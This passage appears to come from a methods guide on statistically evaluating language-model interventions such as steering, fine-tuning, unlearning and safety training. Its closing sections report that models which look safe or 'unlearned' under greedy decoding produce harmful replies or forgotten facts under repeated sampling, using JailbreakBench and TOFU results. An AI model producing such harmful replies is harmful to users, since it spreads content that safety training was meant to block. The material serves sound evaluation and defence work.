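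Gao and colleagues tried their test on differences caused by watermarking and by storing the weights with less precision. With an average of ten samples per passage and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power (the rate at which it detects a real difference) of 77.4%. They then tested 31 versions of four Llama models hosted by nine companies, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

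*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, on smaller models, such a test's power to detect reduced precision stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05. It also found large distances between the outputs of copies of the same model, apparently because providers run them with different software. Anyone using such a test on an intervention should run both conditions on the same system and, as a control, compare two sets of outputs from the unmodified model.

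*DiFR* (2025) describes another option, a rank-based test, for evaluators who have token probabilities from a reference model. The test needs only one completion per prompt from the model under test, but typically 100 from the reference model.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare the meanings of replies instead of their tokens. They sample the same number of replies to the original prompt and to a changed one, and convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compute two sets of similarities, one among the original replies and one between the original replies and the replies to the changed prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these sets, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is always finite.

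A permutation test checks whether the effect could be due to chance. It pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the effect size, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 999 random splits give an effect size at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. The test requires no new replies from the model.

Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected medical roles to change the answers little and roles such as a comedian or a child to change them more. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, but the comedian (0.32) and a reviewer for an AI conference (0.28) did. For Gemma-2-9B, only three of the medical roles had significant effects.

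They conclude that small models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit that conclusion, since it responded significantly to three of the four non-medical roles and none of the medical ones. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret without the p-values, since GPT-4's medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25 without a significant change.

A significant result for the comedian doesn't show whether the medical advice changed or the model only added jokes. Gao and colleagues found a clearer case of an unintended difference when they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on the Wikipedia passages, which had nothing to do with programming. After one pass through the examples, the test already detected the change more than half the time. Someone who fine-tuned a model to be more polite could likewise get a significant result even if the model hadn't become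 more polite.

The size of the overall change in a model's outputs doesn't show whether the target behavior changed. Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors adjusted to cause about the same KL divergence on prompts unrelated to that behavior. The steering vectors changed the behavior by an average of 0.124, while the random ones had almost no effect on it.

To show that the intended behavior changed, an evaluator needs a measure of that behavior. Tests that compare the whole distribution of outputs are more useful for finding side effects on prompts where the intervention should make no difference.

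## Planning and analyzing a sampled comparison

An evaluator usually has to sample replies to measure how often a behavior occurs with and without an intervention. The evaluator first fixes the claim, prompts, decoding settings and scorer, then chooses how many prompts to use and how many replies to sample for each, runs both conditions, analyzes the differences prompt by prompt, and reports the result with its uncertainty. The statistical methods are well established, but according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of recent work, evaluators have adopted them unevenly.

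### Deciding what to test

Suppose a developer has built a steering vector to make a model correct users' factual mistakes. A testable claim specifies the behavior, the population of prompts, the decoding settings and the smallest effect worth detecting. The developer might claim that on messages containing a factual mistake, at the product's default settings, the vector raises the rate of corrections by at least 10 percentage points. Writing this down before generating any replies makes it harder to switch later to whichever claim the replies happen to support.

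The prompts should be a random sample from the population the claim is about, such as logged messages that contain mistakes, excluding any the developer used to build the vector or choose its strength. A developer who writes ten prompts by hand can draw statistical conclusions about those ten, but has to argue separately that customers' messages are similar.

The developer should sample with the same temperature, top-p, system prompt, length limit and reasoning effort that users get. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can change how often the behavior occurs, as Miller's calculations showed. The scorer needs a fixed criterion, including a rule for replies that break off or make no sense.

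### Two sources of variance

If the developer draws n prompts and samples K replies to each, the average score would come out differently in a repeat of the experiment, for two reasons. The new prompts would have different behavior rates, and the model would also reply differently to the same prompts. The two parts add up:

variance of the average = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

V_between is the variance of the behavior rate r(x) across prompts. V_within is the average across prompts of r(x) × (1 − r(x)), which is the variance of a single yes-or-no score on prompt x. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. In large samples, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

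More samples per prompt reduce only the second part, while more prompts reduce both. Miller illustrates this with behavior rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1. V_between is 1/12, as in the earlier example, and V_within is the average of r minus the average of r², or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing the variance with K samples per prompt by the variance with one gives:

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/12 + 1/6) = (1 + 2/K) / 3

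Compared with one sample per prompt, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of samples cuts it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts always halves the variance. The table shows the standard error in this example for a developer who starts with one reply to each of 100 prompts and then collects more.

| Total replies | Same 100 prompts, more replies to each | More prompts, one reply to each |
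|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement. One reply per prompt gives the lowest variance if independent prompts are free and the total number of replies is fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in MMLU scores to differences between questions. Its budget plan therefore uses all the available questions before adding new wordings of the prompt.

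Some benchmarks have only a few dozen prompts, and adding more can take money or effort. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) developed a method for dividing a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

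### What pairing changes

In a before-and-after comparison, the developer can use the same prompts in both conditions and subtract one rate from the other on each prompt. The variance of the average difference is then:

(V_effect + V_within,0 / K + V_within,1 / K) / n

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the intervention. V_effect is the variance of the intervention's effect, r₁(x) − r₀(x), across prompts. It can be small even when the rates vary widely. For example, if the model corrects some mistakes 80% of the time and others almost never, but the vector adds ten percentage points on every prompt, V_effect is zero.

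Pairing helps whenever the two conditions tend to have high rates on the same prompts. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between different frontier models' scores on the same questions. The correlation between a model and its steered version will often be higher.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025, revised 2026), Wang measured the components of the variance for many pairs of models and benchmarks. The table below shows typical values for HumanEval when models solve about half of its 164 problems.

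| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 12 points to 8, because each reduces only one of the two sources of variance. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

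Averaging several answers per prompt helps more in a paired comparison than in Miller's uniform example because pairing has already removed much of the between-prompt variance. Wang found that most of the remaining variance was usually within prompts. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same coding model, variation within problems contributed about six times as much to the standard error as differences between problems did. Averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per problem.

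These results come only from tests with right and wrong answers. Braun reports steering vectors that work well on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Such a vector could have a much larger V_effect, and extra samples would then help less. Wang also found more variance between problems than within them on one of the benchmarks at a temperature of 0.2.

With enough averaging, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of one model that answers each question correctly with probability 0.60 and another that does so with probability 0.61. The developer should therefore compare the estimated effect with both zero and the smallest effect worth detecting.

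### How many prompts and samples

Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect an average effect of size δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_effect + V_within,0 / K + V_within,1 / K) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ. Squaring their sum gives a factor of about 7.85.

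Suppose the vector raises the rate of corrections on a single prompt from 10% to 20%. Because there is only one prompt, there is no variation between prompts. The variances of single scores are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The formula then gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 196, or about 200 independent samples in each condition.

The same calculation works for an unpaired comparison of averages over many prompts if the developer draws about 200 prompts per condition and samples one reply to each. Twenty prompts with ten replies each are not equivalent to 200 independent samples, because replies to the same prompt share that prompt's behavior rate.

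With paired prompts, the answer depends on how much the effect varies. Suppose a pilot suggests that effects have a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, so V_effect is 0.0225, and that the within-prompt variances are 0.07 and 0.12. To detect an average effect of 10 points, the developer would need:

| Replies per prompt in each condition | Prompts | Total replies in each condition |
|---|---|---|
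| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 2 | 93 | 186 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 |
| 10 | 33 | 330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

If prompts are easy to get, one reply to each of 167 prompts takes the least work. If a person has to write and check every prompt, 48 prompts with five replies each may take less. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so its smallest prompt counts are too low.

A pilot needs at least two replies per prompt to show how much of the variance is within prompts. Repeated replies also let the developer find individual prompts with unusual results. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen use the share of correct answers to each prompt to look for errors in a benchmark.

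When K is small, the variance of the estimated effects overstates V_effect, because sampling makes the estimates differ even if the true effects are all equal. The developer has to subtract the variance that comes from sampling. On a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question, Wang found that estimates were off by about 70% without this correction, even with 2,000 questions.

Miller's worked example contains an error that anyone reusing it should correct. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, using 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5. The correct variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.

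### Running both conditions with the same random numbers

An evaluator who controls the sampling software can reduce within-prompt variance by using the same random numbers in both conditions. In the Gumbel-max trick, one standard way to sample a token, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for each token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

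Once the random numbers are fixed, a reply depends only on the model and the prompt. If the computation is repeatable, any difference between a reply with the intervention and a reply without it comes from the intervention. A pair of greedy completions has the same advantage, but with shared random numbers the evaluator can sample at the temperature users get and compare as many pairs of replies as needed.

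Suppose a vector raises the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" from 0.49 to 0.51. If the answers with and without the vector are sampled independently, they differ about half the time, mostly by chance. Using the same random numbers for both reduces this to 2%, and every difference is then a change from "no" to "yes". The average difference is 0.02 either way, but sharing random numbers cuts the variance of the difference per pair from about 0.50 to 0.02. The method is more useful for longer replies, since the evaluator could read the probabilities directly for a one-token answer.

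In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared models on benchmarks using the same random numbers for each. On computer science questions, this estimated the difference between two small Llama models as accurately as independent sampling did, with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models. It was almost zero for very different models, because their scores were uncorrelated even with the same random numbers.

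Steering and light fine-tuning should often produce models similar enough for the method. It also requires both conditions to share a vocabulary, which an intervention on a single model normally leaves unchanged. However, the method reduces only the variance within prompts, so if the effect differs greatly between prompts, the evaluator still needs more prompts.

Setting the same random seed at the start of both runs may not keep their random numbers matched. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. A vaccine changes who gets infected, so simulations with and without it use random numbers at different rates, and later events no longer receive matching ones. Similarly, if a steered reply is shorter, a program with a single stream of random numbers will start the next reply at a different point in the stream. The evaluator can avoid this by generating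 the numbers separately for each prompt, sample and token position.

Even then, the replies become less alike after their texts first differ. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found in an economic simulation that shared seeds reduced variance when the paired outcomes were positively correlated and made no difference when they were uncorrelated. A negative correlation would increase the variance.

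Shared random numbers leave the average difference in scores unchanged, but they can change win rates, which count how often a judge prefers one model's reply to the other's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared a Llama model with a compressed version of it and got 24% more ties with shared random numbers. The two models shared first place in a ranking of six under independent sampling, but the original was alone in first place under shared random numbers. A report of win rates should therefore state which sampling method the evaluator used.

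Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to individual texts in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They took a text from the original model, inferred random numbers that could have produced it, and ran the changed model with those numbers. This gives one possible version of what the text would have been after the intervention. Another sampling procedure with the same output distribution could give a different one.

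One study looked for side effects of steering, fact editing and instruction tuning by comparing continuations of the beginnings of 500 Wikipedia sentences, which had little to do with any of the interventions. All three methods changed some of the continuations. Fact editing changed the least, but 10% to 15% of the text still differed, as small changes in early tokens accumulated into different content.

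In another test, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 texts that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new texts mentioned Rome, while the rest still mentioned Paris. A researcher who published just one original text and its regenerated version could have presented the edit as either a success or a failure. The edit also changed unrelated details. In one text, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

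### Analyzing one prompt

Suppose the developer samples 20 replies to a single message in each condition. The model corrects the user's mistake in 2 replies without the vector and 9 with it. If the vector did nothing, the 11 corrections would be spread at random over the 40 replies. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven. That probability is 0.0155 in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03.

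The usual formula for a confidence interval works poorly with so few samples. For 2 out of 20, it gives an interval from −3% to 23%, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 3% to 30%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a simple Bayesian interval for the difference between two rates. The method starts by treating all values of each rate as equally likely, then uses the data to compute a distribution of plausible values for each. Software draws many values from both distributions, subtracts them in pairs, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. In this example, the interval for the increase in the correction rate runs from 6 to 56 percentage points, so the developer can be fairly confident that the vector changed the model's behavior on this message but knows little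 about the size of the effect.

Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, so it will miss some real effects in small samples. It also assumes that the samples are independent, so if the developer used shared random numbers, the right test is one that compares the replies pair by pair.

The p-value applies only to this one message, however small it is. Another thousand samples would measure the effect on this message more precisely but give no information about the effect on other messages.

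### Analyzing several prompts

Now suppose the developer tests eight messages, with 20 replies to each in both conditions.

| Message | Corrections without the vector | Corrections with the vector | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +0.70 |
| 5 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | +0.05 |
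| 6 | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +0.55 |
| 7 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | −0.05 |
| All | 12 of 160 | 36 of 160 | +0.15 |

If the developer pools the replies and treats them as 160 independent samples per condition, the standard error is 3.9 points and the 15-point increase looks highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

A claim about messages of this kind, though, rests on only eight independent observations, one difference per message. Their standard deviation is 30 points, so the standard error is 30 / √8, or 10.6 points. With eight observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.36. The interval runs from −10 to +40 points, so the data are compatible with no average effect.

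The differences are far from normally distributed, so a randomization test is safer. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), which studies how language learners' errors in a prompt affect a model, uses one. A program swaps the two conditions of each item with probability one half, recalculates the average difference, and does this 10,000 times. The permutation test of Rauba and colleagues is similar but pools all the replies. Here, all the replies to an item stay together, so the test treats the item as the unit.

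With eight messages, the developer can check all 256 combinations of swaps. In 104 of them, the average difference is at least 15 points in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.41. Nearly all the observed effect comes from messages 4 and 6, and their differences have the same sign in half of the combinations.

The vector clearly changed the model's behavior on those two messages. Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.000003 and 0.0004, which remain small even when multiplied by eight to correct for testing eight messages. The developer can therefore claim that the vector increased corrections on some messages, but not yet that it increases them on average across the population of messages.

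Sampling noise accounts for about a tenth of the variance of the differences, so even unlimited replies to these eight messages would reduce the standard error only from 10.6 to about 10.0 points. Adding eight more messages would probably reduce it to about 7.5.

Researchers have made the pooling mistake. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, warns against analyzing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that treating every row of data in one of its tests as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

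### Few prompts and related prompts

Intervals based on the normal distribution tend to be too narrow when there are few prompts. In simulations of a yes-or-no test with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The error was larger with 30 questions or fewer. If all the answers are the same, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty.

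The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the average changes, didn't solve the problem. Bayesian intervals did well in every setting tested, including paired comparisons. Wilson intervals also worked for a single rate. Wang thinks that with 100 questions the errors matter only for very strict significance levels, so a developer with several hundred prompts can safely use the simple formula.

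Prompts can also be related. If the developer writes five versions of each of 40 messages, there are 200 prompts but only 40 independent messages. The simplest solution is to average the differences within each group of related prompts and analyze the 40 averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups each question with its paraphrases and all the replies to them, which reduces 195 prompts to 75 groups in one test and 670 to 52 in another.

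When groups have different sizes, evaluators can use clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores in the same group. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from a calculation that treated the questions as independent. But clustered standard errors also rely on a large-sample approximation. With few groups, Bowyer and colleagues got accurate intervals only from a Bayesian model that included the groups.

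### Uncertainty in greedy scores

Greedy decoding over many prompts removes within-prompt variance, but the score still depends on which prompts are in the test. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the resulting uncertainty for USteer, a method that adjusts a model's hidden states at each token to make the model more confident in its most likely prediction. The paper compares USteer with unsteered greedy decoding on four reasoning benchmarks, using two small models.

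USteer improved the greedy score in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. But the 95% intervals around each score were about ±6 points on the two benchmarks with 229 and 254 questions, and about ±2 to ±3 points on those with 1,221 and 1,319. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals are too wide to support firm claims of statistical significance.

However, these intervals describe each method's score separately, and comparing the methods requires an interval for the difference. The largest gain was on the 229-question benchmark, where Llama-3.2-1B went from 134 correct answers to 145. A paired test would give a p-value of 0.001 if USteer corrected 11 answers and spoiled none, but about 0.2 if it corrected 40 and spoiled 29. Both cases produce the same published scores, so readers would need the results for each question to tell which is closer to the truth.

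Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is usually close to √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy of one model and n is the number of questions. By this rule, the 4.8-point gain has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it is weak evidence. The same model's 3.1-point gain on the benchmark with 1,221 questions is more convincing, because its standard error is about 1.4 points. The rule is approximate, and a steered model may agree with its original more closely than Wang's pairs of models did.

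Liu and colleagues also sampled five runs at each of four temperatures on the 1,221 questions. They reported margins of only ±0.2 to ±0.5 points and described the gains as statistically significant. These margins cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, so they support a claim that USteer helps on these questions but are too narrow for a claim about new ones.

### Trying many layers and strengths

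A developer who tests 320 combinations of layer and strength at the 5% level should expect about 16 significant results even if no combination has any effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a common version of this problem, in which researchers try dozens of prompt formats and temperatures and report only the one that reached significance.

Choosing one setting on separate prompts, as recommended earlier, avoids the problem. If the developer wants to make claims about all 320 settings, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.00016. With eight prompts, the smallest possible two-sided p-value in the randomization test is 2/256, or 0.008, so no setting could pass. The test needs at least 14 prompts to reach the corrected level.

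The Bonferroni correction is stricter than it needs to be when neighboring layers and strengths give similar results. The developer can instead apply the same random swap to all 320 settings, record the largest average difference, and repeat this for each swap. Comparing the largest observed difference with these maximums accounts for both the number of settings tried and the similarity between them.

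To test whether the choice of layers mattered in USteer, Liu and colleagues steered the lower, middle or upper layers of Qwen-2.5-3B and reported the best of nine strengths for each. Accuracy rose from 68.56% to 69.00%, 69.43% and 69.43%, respectively, which is one, two and two more correct answers on 229 questions. Picking the best of nine strengths could easily produce such gains by chance, so they are poor evidence that steering works at every depth.

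### What to report

A reader should be able to check the claim and repeat the analysis. The report should include:

- the claim, the smallest effect worth detecting, and whether the evaluator fixed both before seeing any results
- where the prompts came from, how many there were, how many independent groups they formed, and how many replies the evaluator sampled for each
- the model version, system prompt, temperature, top-p, length limit and reasoning effort in each condition, and whether the conditions shared random numbers
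- the scorer and its criterion, its error rates in each condition, and the number of broken replies
- the behavior rate in each condition, the average paired difference, and an interval for that difference, with the method and the unit of analysis
- how many prompts went up, went down or stayed the same, with the counts for every prompt in a separate file
- every layer, strength, wording or checkpoint the evaluator tried, and which prompts determined the final choice
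- a few pairs of replies chosen at random, labeled as examples

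## Measuring rare outputs: evidence from unlearning and refusal

Developers sometimes want an intervention to eliminate a behavior. Safety training, for example, should stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. Unlearning, a form of further training, should make a model lose specific information, such as a private address or the text of a copyrighted book, while keeping its other abilities. A greedy completion that lacks the unwanted content is weak evidence that either method has worked.

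### The chance of at least one occurrence

Suppose a model shows a behavior on some prompt at a rate q. A single sample lacks the behavior with probability 1 − q, and k independent samples all lack it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Therefore:

P(at least one occurrence in k samples) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a model produces a behavior in 1% of its outputs, an evaluator who draws 100 independent samples has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance requires 299 samples.

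When q is small, the chance of at least one occurrence depends almost entirely on q × k, the expected number of occurrences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The chance of at least one harmful reply per day is again 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without one. The paper puts this chance at about 1, which is actually the expected number of harmful replies per day.

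### What zero occurrences can show

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate when an evaluator has drawn n samples and found nothing. A rate of q would produce n clean samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 occurrences in 1,024 samples, the bound is 0.29%. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same answer.

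| Samples, all without the behavior | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.45% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |

If a single random sample does not contain the output being measured, we can rule out only rates of that output above 95%, at 95% confidence. A greedy completion doesn't support even that conclusion, because it isn't a random draw.

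If the behavior occurs a few times, the Clopper–Pearson method extends the calculation by finding the rate at which that many occurrences or fewer would have a 5% probability. For 5 occurrences in 1,024 samples, this upper bound is about 1.0%.

A low upper bound doesn't show that the intervention caused the low rate. If the original model's rate was already 0.2%, a set of 1,024 samples from it would be entirely clean 13% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to sample the original model too.

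The bound also covers only the prompts that the evaluator sampled. Even if the evaluator draws 1,024 prompts at random and gets one clean sample from each, the result limits only the average rate over the population. The model could still show the behavior every time on 0.2% of prompts.

### Forgotten facts that return under sampling

Scholten and colleagues began this line of work in 2024. They took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, asked it questions about the books, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. When they sampled replies, the upper bound on the leakage rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

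How to interpret that result depends on the number of samples. With 43 samples per question, the 99% upper bound would be above 10% even for a question that never produced a leak. But the paper's appendix gives defaults of 1,024 samples, 99% confidence and a top-p of 0.9. With that many samples, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 or more of them leak. For more than a third of the questions, then, the model gave the keyword in roughly 8% or more of its replies, and the greedy evaluation missed this. Some of those replies could be correct guesses, and finding out how many would require testing a model that was not trained on the books with the same questions.

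Greedy decoding did better in another of their tests, on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the profiles of invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Scholten and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. For two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average score of the sampled replies matched the greedy score. A greedy evaluation would therefore have been enough to support a claim about average leakage after these methods, but it would not have shown that scores varied considerably between samples, with some replies revealing much more than the average.

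Scholten and colleagues propose a score for use during development that adds twice the standard deviation of leakage across replies to its mean. If each reply leaks either everything or nothing, a model that leaks in half of its replies scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is higher than the score of 1 for a model that leaks every time.

They also give an upper bound for graded scores on how often a reply exceeds any chosen level of leakage. The bound holds for all levels at once, which makes it loose. With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, it can't fall below 4.7%, even if every reply scores 0. An evaluator who cares about a single level can choose it in advance, count the replies above it, and use the exact bound, which is 0.45% if no replies exceed that level.

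### Worst of k and the need for a control

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure unlearning by the worst of k, defined as the expected highest leakage score among k samples. The simplest estimate comes from drawing k samples and taking the maximum. They get a less noisy one by drawing n = 200 samples and calculating the average maximum over all possible subsets of k. If c of the n samples leak and the score is 0 or 1, the estimate is:

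leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the probability that a random subset of k samples contains no leak. For graded scores, the estimate is the average of the formula's results at every threshold from 0 to 1.

The estimate is unbiased, but for a single question it can jump when k is close to n. If none of 200 samples leaks, leak@128 is 0. One leak raises it to 128/200, or 0.64, and a second raises it to 0.87. Averaging over many questions makes the estimate much steadier.

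The table gives average results on TOFU for a small Llama 3.2 model, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 1. A classifier scores each reply by checking whether it implies the correct answer. The retrained model is the control, since it was never trained on the profiles that the other models were meant to unlearn. RULE is the paper's own method, and the other methods in the table are earlier.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
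|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forgotten data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
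| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

The control scores 0.622 at k = 128, although it has nothing to leak. With 128 attempts, a model can often guess an author's field or birthplace, and the classifier has 128 chances to make a mistake. LoUK's score of 0.602 is slightly lower than the control's, though without that comparison it would look like a serious failure. The original model, gradient difference and both versions of NPO score clearly above the control, so the conclusion that unlearning left information behind still holds for gradient difference and NPO.

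A question from another benchmark, built on news articles, shows how such guesses arise. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Three unlearned models and the retrained model, which had never seen the article, all gave irrelevant greedy answers but produced "669" in the worst of 64 samples. Producing "669" is therefore not proof that the unlearned models had kept the article.

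RULE repeatedly samples the model, collects the replies that leak, and trains against them. The resulting model scores 0.041 at k = 128, while a model that had merely lost the information would score about 0.62, so RULE taught the model to avoid correct answers. This may suit a developer who wants to keep users from extracting the information, but it doesn't make the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

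Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty in the table as a remedy. It concentrates the model's probability on fewer replies about the forgotten material, so that samples vary less. In this test, NPO leaked slightly more with the penalty than without it at every k.

Reisizadeh and colleagues write that the ranking of methods stays the same across almost all benchmarks as k and the decoding settings change. LoUK and BLUR-NPO are an exception, because LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 (0.049 against 0.109) but more at k = 128 (0.602 against 0.552). The table has no margins of error, so the gap at k = 128 may be partly noise.

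Such reversals can happen because leak@1 is the average leakage rate, while leak@128 is closer to the share of questions that ever leak. A model that always leaks on 10% of questions and never leaks on the rest scores 0.10 at every k, while a model that leaks 1% of the time on every question scores 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.72 at k = 128.

Extrapolating from a fitted curve can miss a reversal in how two methods rank. The paper fits a curve to each method's results, with one parameter for how fast leakage grows. At k = 128, the curves rank LoUK and BLUR-NPO in the wrong order, giving 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO.

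The decoding settings matter as much as k. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with k at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it did grow at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. When top-p is 0.2, any token with a probability of at least 0.2 is always chosen if it is the most likely one, so sampling is nearly greedy. A low worst-of-k score under such settings is weak evidence that leakage will be low for users with less restrictive settings.

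A score of zero can also come from a broken model. On open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with NPO leaked nothing at any k because it wrote gibberish.

### Refusals under repeated sampling

Scholten and colleagues also sampled replies from Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks on safety training. Greedy decoding generally suggested that the models were safe, but the upper bounds on the rate of toxic replies indicated that none of them was. In the examples where they plot all 1,024 replies to one request, the average toxicity is well above that of the greedy reply. Greedy decoding therefore gave a poor estimate even of the average here, unlike in the gradient ascent and gradient difference tests. A bound above zero doesn't by itself show that a model is unsafe, because with 1,024 samples even a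 model that never wrote a toxic reply would have a bound of 0.45%.

Angell and colleagues ran a much larger test. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around safety training). For each request, they compared one greedy reply with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
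|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 samples per request, even rare errors by the judge model matter. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests to a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge makes fewer errors, at most about one in 50,000 replies if its error rate is the same for every reply. But the rate may be higher for some models' replies, so evaluators should read the flagged replies before reporting a figure like 74%.

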